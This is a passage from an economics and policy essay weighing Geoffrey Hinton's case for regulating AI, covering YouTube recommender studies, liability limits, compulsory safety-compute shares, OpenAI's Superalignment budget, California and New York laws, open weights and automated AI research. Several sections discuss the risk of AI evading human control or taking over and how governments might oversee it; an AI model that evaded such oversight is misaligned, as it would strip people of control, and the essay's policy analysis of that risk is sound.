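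Many early studies showed that a path to extreme videos existed, but not how many people took it or whether they would have found the videos anyway. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to reduce what it calls borderline content. It said that watch time of such videos from recommendations then fell by 50 per cent, but outsiders had not checked this figure against viewers' behaviour. The stronger studies mostly use data from after the change, so they cannot show whether Hinton's description was accurate before it.

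Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that pose as viewers. Each one watched 100 videos of one political leaning, from very left to very right, and then followed YouTube's suggestions for up to 20 more. On a scale from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right, the average slant of the congenial videos they watched showed a real but tiny shift, from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. Channels on the researchers' lists of conspiratorial, extremist and similar content never supplied more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations, yet over 32 per cent of the puppets received at least one such recommendation.

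A sock puppet has no preferences, so this audit could not show what a real viewer would have watched without the recommender. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then continued with what the person had actually watched next, while the other three each followed YouTube's suggestions by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within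 about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, a study of 1,639 people using their own YouTube accounts in late 2020. According to the blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), half chose videos freely and half had to follow a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Those who chose freely drifted towards their own side, while the difference between liberals and conservatives largely disappeared among those who followed a rule. The recommender offered a narrowing range of similar material, but Brown and colleagues found no path towards more extreme videos. They also found that it pulled everyone towards moderately conservative videos. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*,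 an audit with 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion about the direction of the slant. A regulator who wanted to correct the slant would first have to decide which finding to rely on.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) tracked the web browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Only 6 per cent saw any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on such videos. Under the study's strict test, viewers fell down a rabbit hole only if they followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel while not subscribed to that channel or any other of its kind. Three per cent of participants did so at least once. Chen and colleagues call this result a lower bound and add that the most susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019.

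In these records, people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85 per cent of views of such channels, and nearly half of all visits to those videos came from links outside YouTube. A charge on extreme *recommendations* would therefore not affect most of that viewing. A rule about which channels YouTube may host, or share advertising money with, would affect more of it, but would involve the government much more directly in deciding what people may say.

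The best recent evidence for Hinton's case comes from France. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section in the twelve weeks before the 2022 presidential election. Over more than 12,000 sessions, the bots collected 1.31 million recommendations. Far-left and far-right politicians' videos received hundreds of thousands of these, while videos from centrists and moderates of the left and right received fewer than 1,500 in total.

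Newcomers to the news section met an odd selection of politicians from the first step. The imbalance hardly grew after that, so this does not show viewers sliding towards extremes. Figeac and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube favoured these politicians or they posted more. They also classed politicians by party, not by what each video contained. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, their leading far-left example, won about 22 per cent of the first-round vote, so much of this material was hardly fringe. Still, the finding exposes a gap in the American studies, because a recommender can moderate the habits of heavy partisans and still give newcomers a lopsided start.

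### Whether feeds change minds

A one-sided feed harms outsiders mainly if it changes what viewers think or do. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four randomised experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. For some, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the split was even.

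The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. The largest statistically reliable shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in a single experiment. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed some people increasingly extreme videos and others videos that stayed equally extreme, and found no difference in their views afterwards.

That is strong evidence that an evening on YouTube doesn't radicalise ordinary people. It is much weaker evidence about years of use, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group. If one viewer in 10,000 turned violent, the harm could be large, but this experiment would be too small to detect it.

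Longer experiments on other platforms have found more. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 people took part for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved to the right on some questions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, according to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. If the same is true elsewhere, a late rule may prevent further harm without undoing the harm already done.

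*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment around the 2024 US election in which researchers paid young adults to follow particular video creators and quizzed them on the content. Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved left on policy, so sustained viewing can evidently persuade people. But the participants watched because they were paid, so the experiment does not show that a recommender would have led them to those creators.

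*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) comes closest to the slow process Hinton describes. The study combined a year of Americans' YouTube histories with surveys at the start and end that asked whether they would support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. The 52 people who had become markedly more extreme watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance than the 286 people whose views had stayed stable. However, angry people may simply like angry videos, and the more extreme group's exposure to anger fell over the year, which does not fit a steady slide into extremism.

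Chandio and Nithyanand also raise the possibility that creators, who adapt to whatever the recommender rewards, will make angrier videos for everybody if it rewards anger. Most experiments miss this effect, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design held the supply of videos largely fixed. The effect could harm viewers who never receive a slanted recommendation, and nobody has measured it well.

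### What a calmer feed would cost the company

Hinton also assumes that the less harmful design earns less. *WatchLens* (2026) offers some support from a small test platform for short videos. People watched for longer in total when the platform recommended videos similar to the last one than when it recommended a more varied selection, but they were about equally likely to leave the platform. The experiments by Liu and colleagues had less consistent results. Slanted recommendations added 7.3 minutes to the viewing time of one group of moderates and took 4.9 minutes off another's.

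*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension re-ordered, replaced or added posts in the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen users, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The study included 9,386 people. Some of the five new rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, one of them also pushed down insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year in the US over the long run, so the new rankings reversed about two and a half years of growth.

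The effect on use was small and mixed. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which might eventually drive some of them away. Time is only a rough guide to advertising income, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the test did not include YouTube. Even so, these effects seem too small to cost a company three-tenths of its profit, as in the worked example.

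This complicates Hinton's example but partly helps his case. If B earned 9.9 instead of 7, society would gain from the switch as long as A did just 0.1 more harm than B, so modest evidence of harm can justify a rule that costs the company little. If the calmer feed earned more, as may be true of X, judging by its figures, the company would need only better information about its users, not a rule.

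Hinton's claim that YouTube draws ordinary viewers towards ever more extreme videos has done badly in nearly every strong test of the system since 2019, though he is right that such feeds favour engagement and serve up more of the same. The open questions concern long exposure, small groups of vulnerable people and what creators choose to make. A legislature that regulated now, as Hinton advises, would risk charging platforms for a harm of 8 when the true harm was 2. A more defensible first step is to make platforms find out how much harm they cause. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest ones to assess the risks their recommenders pose to public debate, and Figeac and colleagues argue that those assessments should cover what a newcomer sees as well as the effects of personalisation.

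None of this refutes the general mechanism. The scam adverts that copied Bartlett's voice would have been a better example, because they obviously harmed identifiable people.

### When to regulate and when to let people sue

A government that can't estimate harm in advance can rely on liability instead of regulation. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when each method works better.

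Liability usually has two advantages over regulation. A company often knows far more about its own risks than an official does, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge, which partly answers Hayek's objection. Liability also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

Two other factors favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it could do, or it may expect never to be sued, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or cannot be traced to its cause. In either case the threat of damages is too weak to make the company careful. Shavell concluded that the best policy would often combine regulation with liability.

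Someone who loses money to a scam that uses a fake Bartlett knows what happened, but the sum is usually too small to justify suing Meta unless victims can sue as a group. It is much harder to sue over political division, because no one could prove which video turned a neighbour hostile. So if a feed does serious harm by dividing people, liability won't correct it.

For a frontier model, the main obstacle is that the possible loss can exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, a court can take no more than that, so the developer's expected loss is 1 per cent of that amount, or $1 billion. The victims bear the other $9 billion of expected harm.

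Now suppose a safety programme costing $3 billion would remove the risk. The programme would be worthwhile for society because it would avoid $10 billion of expected harm, but the company would spend $3 billion to save itself only $1 billion. Even a careful and honest company could turn it down because it would lose money for shareholders.

Strict liability, which Porcaro proposed for advanced AI, would not close this gap, because it does not increase what the company can pay. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of what insurers could cover. A company worth more than $1 trillion, such as Google's parent Alphabet, could in principle pay the damages in full. The threat of damages therefore deters large companies more than start-ups, unless a large company puts its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. If the disaster were human extinction, no one would be left to bring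 or hear a lawsuit.

This is the best economic argument for Hinton's view that governments must act before harm occurs, and it doesn't depend on any claim about greed. But Shavell's point about knowledge still counts against Hinton, because developers understand their models better than any official does, and a regulator that demanded the wrong $3 billion programme would waste the money. Rules made in advance can also hold back useful products. The argument shows that liability alone will produce too little caution about disasters, but it doesn't establish what a regulator should require.

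### Joshua Gans's reply

Few economists have answered Hinton by name. One who has is Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor. In 2023, soon after Hinton left Google, Gans replied to his early warnings about fake content and superintelligence. Hinton made his argument about profit to Bartlett two years later.

Gans accepted that AI would flood the internet with fake content but expected the market to respond. When people cannot trust what they read, they turn to publishers and authors with a reputation to protect, which makes such a reputation profitable. He expected a few messy years and then a new balance, which a technical system for tracing information to its source could bring about sooner.

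This argument works well for readers who will look for the truth. It works less well for people harmed by what others believe, such as a candidate who loses votes because of a fake video. Bartlett's case is also a problem for it, since the scammers copied him because his listeners trusted him. A reliable way to trace the adverts would have helped, but Meta would have had to adopt it, and it was earning money from the adverts.

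In a second post, *The discourse about AI is weirdly terrible*, Gans argued that quarrels about AI risk are really about regulation, and that three questions should be asked in order: whether there is a problem, whether it needs a collective solution, and whether anyone knows a workable one. Where the answers are uncertain and intervention is costly, he wanted experiments first, even if some harm occurred in the meantime: "you take the hit for the sake of learning." But he also quoted the writer Ted Chiang's fear that corporations using AI would wreck the environment and the working class in pursuit of shareholder value, and agreed that market competition would probably have that result.

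The research on YouTube supports Gans's view. Many people thought the problem was obvious, but the experiments showed that it was at least different from what they had supposed. However, his method depends on society surviving the harm. He conceded that he did not know how to run the experiment for an AI that might kill everyone, and suggested only that investigation had helped with viruses and nuclear bombs.

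For that case Gans turned to a model by the economist Charles Jones, which weighs the wealth AI could bring against the chance that it ends humanity. Let *g* be the yearly growth that AI adds, *d* the yearly chance that it kills everyone, and *v* the value people place on staying alive compared with what they consume. Society should keep developing AI as long as *v* is smaller than *g* divided by *d*. If *g* is 10 per cent and *v* is 6, society carries on at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, where the ratio is 10, but stops at once at 2 per cent, where it is 5. Gans reported that Jones's own results divide just as sharply, with development continuing for many more decades at 1 per cent and halting immediately at 2. If AI also helped people live longer, they would accept more risk.

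Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, which he calls a gut feeling. Spread over several decades, that could be well under 1 per cent a year, and at that level going ahead would be the better choice under the model. So a person can share Hinton's fears and still reject a halt, as Hinton himself does. But nobody can measure this risk, and a small error in the estimate reverses the model's result.

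Jones's model also assumes a decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and deaths. An AI company counts its own profit, and it can lose no more than its assets. It would therefore keep going at levels of risk where the society in Jones's model would have stopped.

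## Duties to fund safety work and report tests

A developer that can lose no more than its assets has too little reason to spend money on preventing a disaster. Hinton therefore wants governments to act before anything goes wrong, by requiring AI companies to put a large share of their resources into safety research, test their models and report the results. California and New York have passed laws on testing and reporting, but the spending requirement is still a proposal.

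### How large a share

In June 2024, Hinton said companies should devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to studying how an AI might evade human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. He wanted experiments on systems slightly less intelligent than people, while people still had a chance of staying in charge. That month he also told a Toronto conference that governments should force the big companies to run such experiments, as Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run 'lots of safety experiments'* (2024) reports.

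He had been vaguer in a public interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 31 May, when he asked for "comparable resources" for safety and likened the duty to making an oil company clean up its waste dumps. The quotation is from Digital Watch's automatic transcript, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set a different target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. They ask large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A company could meet one target and miss the other, because a budget includes salaries as well as chips, and ethical use includes work on bias that has little to do with losing control of AI. They only appeal for this spending,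 and Hinton went further when he asked governments to compel it.

Neither figure comes with a calculation. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications deal with safety, which suggests there is room for a large increase but does not show how large it should be.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Hinton doubts that companies will spend this much unless a government makes them, and OpenAI had just given him an example. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever to find ways to control AI smarter than people. It promised this work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

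In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised amount. Managers gave it far less in the ordinary quarterly budget and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing jobs or shares, but they agreed on the main fact, and Leike complained in public that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

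Hinton told Thompson that this was an experiment in which safety competed with profits, and that profits had clearly won. He granted that the conditions were poor, because OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a funding round. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse afterwards, though one said it had existed from the start. A feud inside the company may therefore explain part of what Hinton attributed to profit.

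The episode is better evidence about voluntary promises than about motives. According to one source, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost everything in the final year. The promise also covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total by July 2026. A legal duty would need a clear definition and someone outside the company with the right to check compliance.

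### Why Hinton turns to governments

Hinton wants these duties to be compulsory because AI companies compete. Google had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he says, but kept them inside the company because it feared for its reputation if they said prejudiced things. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he adds that Google did not want to interfere with its search business. These commercial reasons for caution gave way once OpenAI and Microsoft had a rival product.

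Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that if one company slowed down now, the others would carry on. A rule that applied to every company would be "equally difficult for all of them", and he thought they might not even object. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose growth model Gans used, described the same problem to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab has reason to race whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down.

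The rule would also have to apply to foreign competitors. If only one country imposed the share, its developers would be in Google's old position, because rivals abroad could move first. Hinton expects governments to cooperate against an AI takeover because none of them wants one, but he told Zhao that he did not expect the United States to join in while Donald Trump was in power.

Thompson suggested that governments could pay for the research themselves. Hinton replied that few could afford it. Canada had recently put $2 billion into compute for universities and start-ups. He called this a lot for Canada but nothing compared with what the big companies could spend.

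### What a spending share measures

Economists often object to rules that fix how much a firm must put into a task, because the firm can comply without achieving anything. This objection applies with some force to the share Hinton wants firms to put into safety work. An inspector can see whether an oil company has cleaned up a dump, but can't watch 10,000 chips run safety experiments and see how much danger the experiments have removed.

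A company could also relabel work it would have done anyway as safety research. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that outsiders can count a developer's chips, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

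Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety research. The government would then choose the researchers, so companies could not relabel their own projects as safety research. However, outside researchers would still need access to the companies' best models.

Crude rules are defensible where nobody can measure results. Governments require nurseries to employ a minimum number of adults per child, though a full staff does not guarantee good care. Requiring AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research could work similarly if independent auditors decided what counted as such research.

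### Who would give up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to be taken from other uses. In Gan's model, a developer initially uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for serving customers. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute used for it.

If a government ordered this developer to raise safety's share of its compute to 25 per cent, the middle of Hinton's range, the extra 20 points could come from capability research or from customers. Taking them from capability research would cut its share from 50 to 30 per cent and slow it to √(30/50), or about 77 per cent, of its former speed. Taking them from customers would not delay new capabilities, but customers would lose 44 per cent of their compute.

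Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends largely on whether customers can use the research chips once the developer has reached its goal. If they can use them straight away, each month of delay is a large loss to customers, and Gan finds it better to take compute from customers now. If they can't use them at all, slowing research does less harm. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from research is the better choice in the model even if customers could later use every chip.

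In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed. A safety programme that reduces customers' services by 11.5 per cent during the dangerous period lowers it to 51 per cent, provided most of the effort comes early, when new knowledge can protect against more of the later danger. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. More than half of the danger remains in both cases, even though Gan assumes that safety research works. Gan treats the starting risks as assumptions, not forecasts.

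### Jones's estimates

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and asks what share of national income people should give up to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones combines this with the size of the risk and the effect of spending on it:

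*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of a life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If *δ* is 1 per cent, *V* is 180 and *η* is only 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, so people should spend nearly 1.8 per cent of their income on safety.

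Jones chose low values for that rough calculation. His main case again assumes a 1 per cent risk, this time within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. That reduction is small, but a third of 1 per cent of the US population is more than a million people. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

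Most of the model's inputs are guesses, so Jones ran it 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in almost all the others.

The cases where the model's best level of spending is zero matter for Hinton's proposal. Spending is worthwhile in the model only if *ξ* × *T* × *W* is greater than 1, where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is the value of removing that risk, in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best level of spending would be zero.

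Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the very low probabilities they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare a risky future with one in which the danger has gone, so their figure is the most society should pay for complete success, and research that may fail is worth less.

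One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. A 25 per cent share of compute would reach that sum only if developers spent over $1.2 trillion a year on compute, so Hinton's proposal is not extravagant by Jones's standard. However, the estimates cover any spending that lowers the risk, which could include vaccines against engineered viruses. They do not show that the companies' own safety teams could use that much money well.

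The complaint about inputs matters less if safety research works at all well, because the stakes are high enough to justify a good deal of waste. If the research hardly works, a compulsory share is a cost with almost no benefit, however honestly companies spend it.

### The rest of the *Science* paper

Bengio and colleagues did not rely on spending alone. They also proposed that:

- governments set up expert regulators that concentrate on the few most powerful models and leave small models and low-risk academic research alone;
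- developers register key facts about frontier models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, while governments monitor the use of supercomputers;
- outside auditors get full access to a model from the start of its development;
- developers make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits;
- courts and regulators hold developers liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented;
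- governments prepare to license exceptionally capable systems, restrict what they may do, demand security against state hackers, and halt development if worrying abilities appear.

Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability and would relax if progress slowed. Until the rules were ready, companies would publish "if-then" commitments, stating which precautions they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

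Much of this plan depends on tests, and the paper openly discusses their limits. A test can show that a model is able to help design a pathogen, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because a different prompt or further training might bring the ability out. Bengio and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. A duty only to test and report is weaker, since a developer could report a clean result that meant little.

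### California's SB 1047

California nearly enacted several of these ideas in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Cheaper models built by further training a covered model could also be covered. Wiener's office said on its California State Senate page that the duties would apply to only a handful of very large developers, and that no existing system was as powerful as the models the bill was meant to cover.

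The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down and test it before release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer would also have had to publish its approach to testing before training began. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

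If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

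In an August 2024 letter, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. The legislature passed it later that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. His point about smaller models is fair, but it is a better reason to add rules for dangerous small models than to have none for large ones. A fixed threshold does go out of date, but according to the California Legislature's summary, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year.

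### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. That December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
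| Safety plan | write it, follow it, and submit to yearly audits | publish it and follow it | publish it and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | yes | no | no |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
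| Status | vetoed in 2024 | in force since January 2026 | due to take effect in January 2027 |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer chooses most of its own limits and then has to keep to them. If OpenAI had written its 20 per cent promise into such a plan, California could arguably fine it for breaking the promise. But a $1 million fine is too small to make keeping the promise more profitable than breaking it for a company of that size, and OpenAI could avoid the risk by leaving the promise out. These laws mainly give regulators, journalists and investors information they can use to pressure the company.

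In July 2026 Hinton asked state legislators in Chicago to make developers test their models and report the results. California already required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It did not tell them which tests to run, so Hinton was asking for more than California required of any developer.

The cost of such paperwork does not rise in proportion to a company's size, so critics of regulation argue that it protects large firms from small ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year in lawyers and engineers, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one with sales of $50 billion. The revenue threshold exempts the smallest firms from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a start-up with rich investors that trained a very powerful model before it had sold anything.

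A 25 per cent spending share takes the same proportion from every company, so it doesn't have this defect. It could still hurt a challenger more than a leader, because the challenger needs its compute to catch up.

### The dispute over open weights

Reporting duties work best when the developer still controls the model. A developer gives up that control by publishing the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, train away its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't recall the copies.

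Hinton opposes publishing the weights of the most powerful models, and has compared it to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the electronics chain. He thinks publication removes the main obstacle for people with bad intentions, because they no longer need the large sums of money and many chips it takes to train such a model from scratch. Adapting a finished model for fraud or biological weapons costs very little by comparison.

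Defenders of open weights, among them LeCun, reply that open weights let start-ups, universities and poorer countries use advanced AI without depending on a few American companies. This objection is awkward for Hinton because he distrusts those companies' pursuit of profit, and a ban would remove some of their cheapest competition. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a related worry about SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would discourage them from sharing their work. She was criticising a bill Hinton supported rather than replying to him. The final bill applied the shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control, and its supporters promised an advisory council on open-source AI, according to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*.

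In the September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton, concede part of the case for openness by saying that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

If that estimate is right, a ban in one country would only briefly delay access to dangerous abilities, unless it also stopped foreign developers from publishing weights. Four months could still be valuable when defence is slower than attack. As Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A rule would fit Hinton's concern and leave most open models alone if it required stronger evidence of safety from developers before they published weights than before they sold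 access.

### Research that AI does for itself

The state laws focus mainly on models that a company offers to the public. Chan and colleagues worry about the period before release, when a developer can use a new model internally to write code, run experiments and build the next model, which then does the same work better. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

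Whether this loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each advance enlarges the automated workforce, but new ideas also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the larger workforce more than offsets this difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are thin and that a shortage of compute or slow experiments could prevent this.

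They find that existing reporting laws either don't cover this internal work adequately or don't specify which figures companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard measures of how much research AI is doing, how fast models are improving and how people oversee the work. Independent evaluators could test a model before the company used it internally, and auditors could work inside the company, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants.

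Chan and colleagues also discuss how governments could slow the process by limiting how far capabilities may increase in a given period, making further development conditional on good safeguards, or preparing to pause particular jobs in a data centre. To encourage safety research, they mention tax incentives, grants of compute and prizes, but not a compulsory share for that research. They warn that a government might abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. The paper is a weak guide to how far Hinton himself would go, because its 22 authors include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it asks policymakers only to "consider" most of its proposals.

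### Whether a ban fits a policy of steering

Hinton went further in October 2025, when he signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

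A ban on one product is a normal part of regulated capitalism, though it looks odd beside the image of a steering wheel. Hinton mentioned asbestos to Thompson as an example of profit-seeking that needed strong rules. Many countries have banned asbestos and kept their construction industries. A company that could not sell superintelligence could still make money from medical AI or tutoring software.

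Hinton rejected a general pause partly because China would not stop if the United States did, and he told Zhao that countries "all want to have the smartest AI", so it is hard to see why they would give up the most intelligent systems. His best answer is that no government wants to lose control to a machine, which gives rivals a common interest that they lack over ordinary AI. That interest would support a treaty only if governments believed the danger was real and could check on each other.

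Inspectors can also identify asbestos, whereas no accepted test shows that a model in training is about to become superintelligent. The experiments Hinton wants on nearly human-level systems would take developers close to that threshold. A workable ban would therefore have to start well below superintelligence, perhaps with the limits on the pace of improvement that Chan and colleagues discuss, which would be a brake in Hinton's comparison with a car.

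### Research that may not succeed

In late 2025 Hinton told Zhao that he had recently found a reason for hope. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Evolution made mothers care strongly about their babies, and he wants researchers to build a similar concern for people into AI. A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code, but he thinks it would not choose to stop caring, just as most mothers would not switch off their feelings for a crying child.

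Companies have little commercial reason to pay for this research. Hinton expects their leaders to dislike the idea, because they picture AI as a brilliant assistant that does what the boss says. A compulsory share could fund work that companies would otherwise neglect. He also proposes national research institutes that would test such methods on each country's most advanced AI and share the results without revealing how the AI works.

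But requiring companies to fund safety research does not guarantee that the research will succeed. Hinton says that nobody has dealt with anything like this before and that everyone is guessing. Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the problem in time, and that if safety remains too difficult, "extreme governance measures" will be necessary to stop companies from cutting corners. In Jones's model, the right amount to spend falls to zero when spending barely reduces the risk. In that case, governments would have to decide whether to let anyone build such a system.

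## Approval before release and the examples of medicines, cars and banks

To decide which AI systems are safe enough to use, a government would need the power to keep a model off the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the developer decide when to release a model and do not give the government the power to block it.

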